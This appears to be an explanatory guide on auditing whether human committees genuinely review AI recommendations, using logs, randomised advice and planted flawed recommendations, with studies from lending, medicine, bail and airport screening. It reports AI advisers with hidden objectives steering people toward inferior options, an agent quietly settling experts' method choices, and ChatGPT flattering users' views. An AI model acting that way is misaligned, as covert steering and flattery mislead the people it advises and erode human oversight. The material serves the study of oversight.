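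Doctors did not necessarily look at each claim for the average of 1.2 seconds. ProPublica described them signing refusals in batches, so the time per claim depends on the size of the batch. The average still limits how much reviewing they could have done. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

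A long time spent on a file is much weaker evidence that someone has done the work. A member can open a file, answer the telephone for 20 minutes and then click "approve". A record of which documents the member opened is more useful than the total time. If the AI got an applicant's income wrong and nobody on the committee opened the payslip, then nobody checked the income against it, however long the file was on screen.

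### Edits, reasons and questions

Many advisory AIs also draft the document that records the decision, and the software can measure how much of the draft people change. The amount of editing is a poor guide to how much the edits matter. A member might rewrite three paragraphs of a refusal letter for tone without changing the refusal, while another might change one digit of an applicant's income and reverse the result. The auditor should count changes to the result, the terms or an important fact separately from changes to the wording. An unedited draft is not a bad sign in itself, since it may have been correct.

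Written reasons are more useful if the auditor compares them with what the AI wrote. A reason that repeats the AI's summary shows only that the member had access to it. A reason that mentions something in the file that the AI left out, such as a letter explaining a missed payment, suggests that somebody read beyond the summary. This evidence is weaker now that a second AI can supply such details, so the auditor can also check when the member opened the relevant document and ask the member about the file in person.

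Asking questions, as Uber did when it interviewed one driver, can show that people want information beyond the recommendation. But if a committee member asks the AI to explain its recommendation, the answer comes from the same system and may repeat the same mistake. A call to the applicant's employer can bring in a fact that the AI never had.

Counting questions has the same weakness as counting edits, because a committee can ask every applicant for another bank statement and never read any of them. The auditor should trace each question to its answer and then to the vote. If 50 questions were all answered and no answer changed a vote, the questions may have been a formality, or the answers may have confirmed that the AI was right.

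### What the log must contain

Most business software records only the final decision and who approved it, which is far too little for this purpose. The lender's log should contain at least the following.

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every application, including any that software settled without a vote | Whether the agreement rate leaves cases out |
| The data that the AI used, with each change and who made it | Whether someone steered the recommendation through the data |
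| The AI version and every recommendation, with the time it appeared | Which advice the committee saw first, and whether the adviser changed |
| Each member's vote and its time, with any initial judgment | Whether the same majority follows the AI |
| The documents that each member opened, and when | Whether members looked at the evidence that mattered |
| Questions, answers and edits | Whether new information or a correction affected the result |
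| Reasons for agreements as well as overrides, and who or what drafted them | Whether the reasons add anything to the AI's own account |
| Whether a person or a program submitted the vote | Whether a human voted at all |

Neither the committee nor the AI's provider should be able to alter the log, and the lender should keep its own copy. The log must also cover the whole period in the test.

Before relying on the log, the auditor should put a few dummy applications through the system and compare the entries with what happened. Timers often start when a page loads rather than when a person starts to read, and some systems record one time for a whole batch of votes. Such an error could make an attentive committee appear to decide in 40 seconds.

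People outside the organisation may have to go to court for records like these, as the litigation over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool shows. Families of two patients who had died sued the American insurer in 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. The families also allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage.

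The case depends on almost the same question as the lender's audit. The insurer's plan documents stated that clinicians would make the coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the use of nH Predict was inconsistent with this (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence gathering to cover only whether it had used the tool instead of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The narrower approach would have made a pattern harder to find, because a few plaintiffs' files cannot show what the insurer's reviewers usually did.

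On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plaintiffs got all or part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. In May the court reset the timetable for further evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over a late change to UnitedHealth's defence (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The families' account of how UnitedHealth used nH Predict was still an allegation nearly three years after they sued.

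### When a measure becomes a target

An organisation worried about a 97 per cent agreement rate might demand more overrides than there are mistakes to correct. Suppose the lender requires its committee to depart from the AI on at least 5 per cent of applications, or 50 a year. The committee has 30 overrides and needs another 20. The lender wants the members to find these by looking harder for mistakes. But if the AI is right on 98.5 per cent of applications, it makes only about 15 mistakes a year, so even a perfect committee could not find 50.

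Members could easily meet the quota with token overrides, which are departures from the advice made only to reach the required number. If they picked the extra 20 applications without reading them, nearly all 20 applicants would get the wrong result. The agreement rate would fall to 95 per cent, and the committee would look more independent even though its members had done no more reading.

Quotas can also distort decisions by pushing staff to agree with the tool. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict had projected. If that is correct, high agreement between the staff and the tool would reflect the managers' instructions as much as the tool's persuasiveness. An investigator would learn more from finding such a target than from any agreement rate, as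 with the minister's policy in Lavender.

The Polish reform gave extra money to job centres that performed better on official measures of efficiency, and they could pass it on to staff as bonuses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that staff then gave places on employment programmes to the more promising candidates, who were more likely to improve the figures. A committee with an override quota has a similar incentive to choose whichever applications satisfy the quota most easily, though the comparison is indirect because the Polish targets concerned results, not overrides.

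Members can game every other measure in the log too. If the lender requires 20 minutes per file, they can leave the file open while they do something else. If it rewards edits, they can make trivial ones, such as changing "large" to "substantial". The British regulator sensibly advises flagging reviewers who routinely agree, but those who know how the flag works then have a reason to disagree now and then.

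Token overrides tend to cluster shortly before a reporting deadline and to involve small loans, where a wrong decision costs the lender little. Members make them as quickly as they approve other applications, and give reasons that include nothing the AI missed. The auditor can check the 30 overrides for these signs, even though this lender has no quota. It is safer still not to reward or punish anyone for the rates, and to use them only to decide which files and members deserve a closer look.

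## Measuring how far the advice moves the decision

In the lender's records, the credit committee agreed with the AI on 970 of 1,000 applications. The records cannot show what the committee would have decided on different advice, because each application received only one recommendation and one decision. To find out, the auditor has to control when the members see the advice, whether they see it, or what it recommends.

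### Recording a view before the advice appears

The simplest change is to have people record an initial judgment before the AI's recommendation appears. The auditor can then compare where they started, what the AI advised and where they ended up. For decisions about an amount, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a loan officer thinks a business can safely borrow £40,000, the AI recommends £60,000, and the officer settles on £55,000. The officer has moved £15,000 of the £20,000 between the two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted its figure. The weight is negative if the officer moves away from the advice, and above 1 if the officer overshoots it.

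The formula works badly when the first two figures are close. If the AI had recommended £41,000 and the officer had still ended at £55,000 for some other reason, the weight would be 15. If the two figures are equal, the formula divides by zero. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how small the gap must be for a case to be excluded. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 could mean that every officer splits the difference, or that half copy the AI and half ignore it.

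The credit committee can only approve or decline, so it can't move partway toward the AI's recommendation. The equivalent measure is the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the final decision matched its recommendation.

The auditor tries this on the committee's next 200 applications, which take ten weeks and include the usual mix of routine and difficult files. Each member votes before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the majority vote counts as the committee's initial view. This view differs from the AI's recommendation in 30 files. After seeing the advice, the committee switches to the AI's view in 24 of the 30, a switch rate of 80 per cent. It never moves away from the AI's view when the two initially agreed.

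Final agreement is 97 per cent, as in the year's records, but the auditor can now see that 12 of those percentage points came from switching. The table compares this committee with an imaginary one that has the same agreement rate.

| In 200 applications | Lender's committee | More independent committee |
|---|---|---|
| Initial view matches the AI | 170 | 192 |
| Initial view differs | 30 | 8 |
| Committee switches to the AI's view | 24 | 2 |
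| Final decision matches the AI | 194 (97%) | 194 (97%) |
| Switch rate | 80% | 25% |
| Agreement that comes from switching | 12 points | 1 point |

The switch rate is imprecise because it rests on only 30 disagreements. Its 95 per cent interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. The 80 per cent rate also may not apply to the other 170 files, had the AI opposed the committee on those, because natural disagreements probably arise mostly on close cases, where the members hold their views less firmly.

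Between the two votes, the members also talk to each other, and some look at the file again. If three members first oppose the AI and two agree with it, one member's switch reverses the committee's decision, and a colleague's argument may have caused the switch. The auditor should count each member's switches separately. On some files, the committee could also discuss the application and vote again before seeing the advice, which would show how often members change their minds without it.

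The AI must not see the initial votes, because a system that adapts to its users might change its recommendation to suit them, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the committee had decided independently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured how far humans and AI agents moved towards each other's wording. Over 40 rounds, people and AI agents in random pairs described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions. Agreement was about as strong in groups where an eighth of the members were AI agents as in groups where three quarters were. In the groups with few agents, the agents appeared to move more towards the humans' original wording, although there were only three of them and the difference could be chance. In the groups with many agents, the humans clearly moved more towards the agents' wording.

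### Withholding the advice at random

An initial vote is an imperfect guide to what the committee would decide without an AI, because the members know a recommendation is coming. The auditor can remove that expectation by hiding the recommendation on a random half of the applications and telling the members beforehand which ones. The AI still produces a recommendation for every application, so the auditor can compare the hidden recommendations with the committee's decisions. If the initial votes were a fair guide, decisions should match the hidden recommendations about 85 per cent of the time and the visible ones about 97 per cent.

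The choice of files has to be random. If the members could choose when to consult the AI, they would probably consult it on the hardest applications, and the auditor could not separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the files.

Comparing only the approval rates could hide the AI's influence. If the advice turned ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals in every 100 applications, the approval rate would stay the same even though the AI had changed a fifth of the decisions. The design also needs many files, because the committee and the AI would agree on most of them anyway. If decisions matched the AI's recommendation on 97 of 100 files with the advice and 85 of 100 without it, the 95 per cent interval for the 12-point gap would run from about 4 to 20 points.

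An average can hide differences between people as well. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. A lender that looked only at its committee's average could miss a similar effect on its best member.

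*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) presents a statistical framework for comparing the accuracy of a judge alone, the judge with an AI, and the AI alone. The judge receives an AI recommendation in a random selection of cases and decides the rest without one. The paper applies the framework to cash bail, the money a court requires from a defendant for release before trial.

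Courts have the same difficulty measuring accuracy as lenders, who never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a judge releases a defendant without bail, the court finds out whether the defendant misses a hearing or commits another offence, but if the judge imposes bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. Imagine two groups of 500 defendants, each including 350 who would cause no trouble if released without bail. Nobody can identify all 350, but random assignment makes their number about the same in both groups. Without the AI, judges release 300 of them and impose unnecessary bail on the other 50. With the AI, they release 320 and impose it on 30. The court cannot identify the 50 or the 30, but it can count the 300 and the 320, because those defendants were released and caused no trouble. The difference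 shows that the advice spared 20 people unnecessary bail. The court can also count the released defendants who did cause trouble, so it can compare both kinds of mistake with and without the AI. This works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision.

When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to their own trial of a pretrial risk assessment, the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model made the decisions less accurate. *Triage Score* (2026) describes similar methods for comparing the three arrangements, using data from a randomised trial in Utah.

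Advice may have changed a judge's decisions even if the judge's accuracy stayed the same, because good and bad changes could have cancelled out. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) addresses influence more directly and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An AI can evidently have an official role in a decision without having much real authority over it.

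Withholding advice from a live lending decision can do harm if the AI would have noticed something the members missed, such as forged payslips. The auditor can limit the harm by revealing the recommendation after a provisional vote and letting the committee reconsider. The provisional vote records what the committee decided without the advice, and the applicant still gets a final decision informed by the advice.

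### Changing the advice at random

The lender's test requires a comparison with the opposite advice, which withholding advice does not provide. The auditor can make this comparison by choosing the recommendation at random. This would be unfair to live applicants, because some would face a recommendation to decline that the AI had not made. The auditor therefore uses 100 closed files, with the names changed in case committee members remember the applicants. All are borderline under the lending policy, so neither recommendation is plainly wrong. For each file, the AI writes the best honest case for approval and the best honest case for refusal. The committee then sees the case for approval on 50 files, chosen at random, and the case for refusal on the other 50.

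The committee approves 42 of the 50 files when the AI recommends approval, and 12 of the 50 when it recommends refusal. The effect of the advice is the difference between the two approval rates:

effect = 42/50 − 12/50 = 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.60

standard error = √(0.84 × 0.16/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) ≈ 0.08

95% interval = 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or about 44 to 76 percentage points

If the committee never does the opposite of what the AI advises just to be contrary, it would approve 24 per cent of the files whatever the AI recommended and decline 16 per cent whatever the AI recommended. Its decision on the other 60 per cent depends on the advice. If the committee is sometimes contrary, more than 60 per cent of its decisions depend on the advice.

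The lender set its threshold for counterfactual influence at half of the difficult applications. The estimate of 60 per cent is above that threshold, but the interval starts at 44 per cent, so the true share could be below half. More files would narrow the interval. For routine applications, the auditor would need a different experiment, because reversing good advice on an easy file usually makes it wrong.

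The auditor can also keep the advice the same and vary its apparent source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed identical student work with a score labeled as either a human's or an AI's. At the lender, this would show whether members defer because of the AI's arguments or because an AI made them.

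In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomised the advice that an AI agent gave to professional analysts. Anthropic, which makes the agent, published the trial in October 2026. Its post about the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

The 50 participants were specialists in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end the service. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on a German AI news site.

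Before making the recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to adjust for differences in the level of productivity or compare changes over time;
- whether to assess all the member farms or only those enrolled in the service;
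- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Each choice was between two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

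The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on these four decisions. They would have matched it half the time by chance, so the effect of the advice was 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option because the agent advised against it, the agent settled 72 of every 100 decisions. The analysts settled the other 28 themselves and happened to match the agent on 14 of them, which brings the total to 86. The lender's committee followed the randomised advice on 80 of the 100 closed files (42 + 38), so its figure comparable to the analysts' 86 per cent is 80 per cent. Its switch rate is also 80 per cent, by coincidence.

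The agent's preference had much less direct effect on the final recommendation, with a difference of 17 points that could plausibly be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that the agent affected the outcome mainly through the earlier choices of method. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues cite the 86 per cent figure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) when they warn that human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision, but the 17-point result is closer to the approvals that concern them.

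Analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for one were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. This difference is better evidence of the agent's influence than an ordinary switch rate, because it excludes changes of mind that would have happened anyway. It also shows that already having a view gives only limited protection against that influence.

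The analysts often left the agent's influence out of their accounts. They were mostly right about which options they had chosen, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. But when asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar result from an experiment that gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. The lender's auditor would therefore learn little by asking members how much the AI influences them.

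*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI among the characteristics that did not reliably reduce the effect on the analysts.

The trial was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The larger limitation is that both options were reasonable, so an analyst with no strong preference lost little by going along with the agent. The result does not show that analysts would accept bad advice 86 per cent of the time, and it does not show whether the agent persuaded them or they simply gave way. Still, the committee is supposed to apply its own judgment about risk to borderline loans, and if the AI settles most of them, it is setting how much risk the lender takes.

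### When the adviser gives way

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no clear effect of advice on how participants chose to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants knew that if they won, the researchers would carry out their decision with real money. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and a control group received no advice. The study had 572 participants, including those who served as advisers.

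| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but a further analysis found only weak to moderate evidence that the advice had no effect. Some people also made large changes that don't show in the averages. Two people cut their planned donations by more than £70 after talking to ChatGPT. Among those who talked to a person, two cut theirs by more than £50 and one raised theirs by £72.

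ChatGPT had little influence on participants, even though they rated it as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, so their opinion of the adviser was a poor guide to its influence. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested in the chats with participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the participants' views. This may explain its small influence, since following advice that is already close to your initial view changes your decision very little.

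An adviser that keeps pushing one option can move a decision much further. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI. The decisions included choosing a fitness tracker and handling a fight with a friend. Some of the AIs had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and these shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

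The lender's AI is more like the adviser that pushes, because it makes its recommendation without access to the members' opinions. If the lender added a chat window where members could argue with the AI, it might start changing its recommendations to agree with them. The auditor would then have to measure its influence again.

### Good switches and bad switches

A high switch rate is not necessarily a problem. If the AI was right in all 24 cases where the lender's committee switched, and the committee was right in the 6 where it kept its own decision, the 80 per cent switch rate was ideal. Measures of appropriate reliance distinguish good switches from bad ones by checking who was right.

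In the earlier example, a doctor and an AI disagree on 370 of 2,000 scans. The AI is right in 285 of these cases and the doctor in 85. The table shows three ways she could respond.

| Doctor's approach | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Switch rate | Mistakes in the 370 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 285 of 285 | 85 of 85 | 100% | 85 |
| Follows it at random, four times in five | 228 of 285 | 68 of 85 | 80% | 125 |
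| Follows it unless the scan gives her reason not to | 280 of 285 | 16 of 85 | 80% | 21 |

The last two approaches have the same switch rate but very different results. Overriding the AI at random is worse than always following it, because the doctor usually replaces a correct answer with her own mistake. The auditor should therefore report how often people accept the AI's advice when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own view when they were right and it was wrong. The careful doctor scores 98 per cent on the first measure and 81 per cent on the second, whereas the doctor who follows at random scores 80 and 20.

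To calculate these rates for the lender, the auditor needs the right answers, which repayment records cannot provide. A better source is a panel of experienced lenders who apply the lending policy to the 30 disputed files without seeing the AI's recommendation or the committee's votes. Some of those files may have no single right answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the standard approach to overreliance assumes there is one, so they measured only whether the advice moved the analysts.

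Their trial also illustrates why influence and quality need separate measures. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 6 per cent of the analyses done with the AI and 55 per cent of those done without it. The groups were not comparable, so the AI may not account for the whole difference. Even an adviser that prevents technical mistakes can decide questions that an organisation meant to leave to its staff.

### How the experiments change behaviour

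The auditor's closed files have no applicant waiting for money and no loan that could go bad. Members may go along with the AI because nothing depends on the result, or take unusual care because they know the auditor is watching. The 60-point figure could therefore overstate or understate the AI's effect on live decisions. The analysts who followed Claude so often were advising a fictional cooperative, whereas the bail and donation studies involved real decisions and found no clear benefit or effect from the advice. Higher stakes might explain some of the contrast, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

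Recording an initial judgment can also change behaviour. In the lender's records, members took a median of 40 seconds to accept a recommendation. If they have to vote before seeing it, they must read at least some of the file, and people often like to stay consistent with a view they have put on record. Both effects would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is in an ordinary week. A member in a hurry might instead record a guess and then adopt the AI's recommendation, which would raise the switch rate even though the member had not formed a real judgment. And if members have learned over the years to judge cases as the AI does, even their first views may partly reflect its influence.

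The donation study cannot show how much it matters to record a first view, because only the participants who received advice had to state one. The auditor can check this by requiring an initial vote on a random half of the live applications and showing the advice on all of them. If members spend three minutes on a file when they have to vote first and 40 seconds when they don't, the switch rate reflects a more careful review than the committee normally gives the lender's loan applications.

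## Planting flawed advice to see whether anyone catches it

In the experiment on 100 closed files, both recommendations were defensible, so the committee did nothing wrong by following the AI. The last requirement of the lender's test is about how the committee responds to bad advice. The AI's natural mistakes are poor evidence of this, because they are rare and the auditor knows only about the ones somebody noticed. The auditor can instead use planted flaws, which are deliberately wrong recommendations that test whether the humans catch them.

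### Setting up the test

The auditor starts with closed applications from earlier years and changes the names and dates. For each one, the auditor writes a recommendation that is wrong under the lending policy and leaves the evidence against it in the file. Two experienced lenders from outside the committee then read the file without the recommendation. If either of them disagrees with the auditor about the right result, the auditor drops the file. A competent person should be able to notice the flaws that remain, though some take more work than others:

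- an easy flaw contradicts a single document, such as a payslip showing half the income that the AI used;
- a medium flaw appears only when someone compares two documents, such as a list of debts and a bank statement with repayments on an unlisted loan;
- a hard flaw takes experience to notice, such as the same spelling mistake on payslips from two employers.

Some flaws should be omissions, such as a fraud warning left out of the AI's report, because a person who would question a false statement may not notice that something is missing. The auditor should plant wrong recommendations to decline as well as to approve. Otherwise a committee that declined anything unusual would do well on the test.

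The auditor also needs to know whether the members could have caught the flaws without the AI. To test this, the auditor prepares 40 pairs of files, matched by kind of problem and difficulty, and tosses a coin to choose which file in each pair gets a flawed recommendation. The committee sees the other file with no recommendation. The auditor adds one pair to the committee's usual 20 applications every week for 40 weeks. The software also hides the recommendation on four real applications a week until the committee has taken a provisional vote, so that the test files without recommendations don't stand out.

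All five members vote on both files. Comparing the committee with one unaided member would be unfair, because groups make fewer mistakes. If five people judge a file independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time.

A vote on a planted file must have no real consequences. The software holds the week's decisions until the auditor has removed the planted ones, so the lender sends no letters and pays out no money on them. Someone must also be ready to answer if a committee member phones the fictitious applicant. If the auditor instead alters the advice on a real application, the committee must see the AI's true recommendation right after the vote and decide again before the applicant hears anything.

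### What the committee caught

The committee rejects 12 of the 40 flawed recommendations (30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 45 per cent). Without a recommendation, the members get 32 of the 40 matched files right (80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 65 to 90 per cent).

| Difficulty | Pairs | Flawed advice rejected | Right without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 7 | 15 |
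| Medium | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 40 | 12 (30%) | 32 (80%) |

difference = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.80 × 0.20/40) ≈ 0.10

95% interval = about 31 to 69 percentage points

The members' results without advice suggest that about 8 of the 40 flaws were too hard for them. They caught 12 of the other 32 and let through 20 they were able to spot. The easy files are the most worrying, because the members got all 15 right without advice but accepted 8 of the 15 flawed recommendations for them.

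The log of opened documents helps explain the misses. In 21 of the 28 files where the committee followed the flawed advice, nobody who voted with the AI had opened the document that contradicted it. In the other seven, at least one of them had opened the document and either missed the problem or deferred to the AI. To identify people who deferred, the auditor could run another batch in which members also vote before they see the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes this stricter measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where people abandon a correct first judgment after wrong advice.

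Lucky guesses make these figures harder to interpret, because there are only two possible decisions. Members who understood 60 per cent of the unaided files and guessed the rest would also get about 80 per cent right. But if the committee had guessed when it had advice, it would have rejected about 20 of the 40 flawed recommendations. It rejected 12, so it was not guessing. The auditor should read the reasons for each rejection to check that the members had found the planted flaw.

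A high catch rate alone would not clear the committee, because a committee that rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 flaws. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. This committee overrides only 3 per cent of the AI's ordinary recommendations and is ten times as likely to reject a flawed one, so it pays some attention, but not enough to meet the lender's standard.

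The committee followed 28 of the 40 flawed recommendations, or 70 per cent. The confidence interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent, entirely above the lender's threshold of half. But the result depends on the mix of flaws. With only the easy flaws, the committee would have followed 8 of 15, or 53 per cent, which is too close to half to support a finding. The auditor must therefore set the mix before the test begins.

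### How many flaws to plant

For a catch rate p, the number of planted flaws needed for a margin of error m is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p at 0.30, the numbers rise quickly.

| Margin of error | Planted flaws | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| ± 14 points | 40 | 40 weeks |
| ± 10 points | 81 | About a year and a half |
| ± 5 points | 323 | More than six years |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many planted flaws. The lender could plant several a week, but then the members would start to expect them. A lender with many committees could combine their results to get a precise average, but it would learn little about any one committee.

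Forty flaws are enough here because the result is far from the lender's threshold. If the committee had rejected 18 of the 40, the interval for its catch rate would have been about 31 to 60 per cent, and the auditor would have had to continue testing.

### Fictitious weapons at airports

*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests screeners at American airports in this way while they work. The X-ray machines insert images of guns, explosives and other threats into the pictures of real bags, and screeners are supposed to identify them. Managers review the results every month, and screeners who find too few must take further training. TSA may replace images that nearly everyone catches, and it rechecks those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult.

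The system worked less well as a source of evidence. In the 2013 financial year, almost 14 per cent of airports sent TSA no results. Software problems with new X-ray machines had kept the test switched off for long periods at some airports, and some older machines could not upload their results automatically. GAO withheld the scores because they were incomplete and sensitive, so the public cannot tell how often screeners catch the projected weapons.

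TSA also sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons or simulated bombs. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that local staff had struggled to keep their tests secret. In 2019 GAO found some likely reasons. At one airport the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. A screener at another said that staff often knew about a test because officials always used the same bag.

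The best-known result comes from separate undercover tests by the Department of Homeland Security. Good Morning America recalls a 2015 report that inspectors had smuggled weapons or explosive materials past TSA 95 per cent of the time. These tests cover the whole checkpoint, including its machines and procedures, so the figure does not measure how carefully screeners look at X-ray images.

TSA's inspection office now tests several checkpoints at the same time and leaves after the first round, because word spreads once screeners discover a test. It also excludes results from officers who have seen the same test item before. The lender's five members sit together, so if one recognises a planted file, the auditor should assume they all know about it.

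### Samples with known answers

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report how often staff override planted flawed proposals. They note that American clinical laboratories must analyse test samples alongside those of real patients or face sanctions. The laboratories are not told the correct results, but they usually know which samples are tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains why this makes laboratories' performance look better than it is. Staff may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would normally analyse a sample once. There are also anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first.

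Laboratory staff do not know that a blind sample is a test. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) reports a pilot study that sent blind and declared samples to 50 commercial laboratories. The laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples than in the declared ones, although the researchers had considerable difficulty running the blind tests.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center overcame many of these difficulties. The center examines evidence for the police, not clinical samples, but its work raises the same problem. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 invented cases, and by 2018 they aimed to make such cases about 5 per cent of each section's workload. Analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily,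 and recognised 51 as tests.

Analysts recognized some tests by small details, such as handwriting too neat for a police officer's or fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The quality staff began writing more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and used drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. They also got permission to submit requests in real officers' names, and told those officers about the tests in case an analyst called with questions. Analysts who identified a test won a Starbucks gift card, and those who guessed wrong paid a dollar. Their explanations of how they recognized the tests helped the staff disguise later ones, but the reward also made analysts more alert to tests.

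After 901 successes in a row, the true failure rate on cases like these is probably no more than about 0.3 per cent, but the run is weaker evidence about harder cases. The quality staff also made mistakes. They once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs when the expected answer was cocaine alone. The lender uses two outside readers to catch the same kind of mistake, because a committee that follows "flawed" advice may be right if the auditor has misread the file.

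### Whether professionals catch wrong advice

The most relevant experiments have tested doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers gave half the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a version with errors planted in three of the six.

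The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. This is an average over all six patients, but the advice was flawed for only three. The errors may therefore have lowered scores by about 28 points on those three cases, if both groups did equally well on the others. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show how many of these patients the doctors would have misdiagnosed by themselves.

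An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
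|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice, where users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

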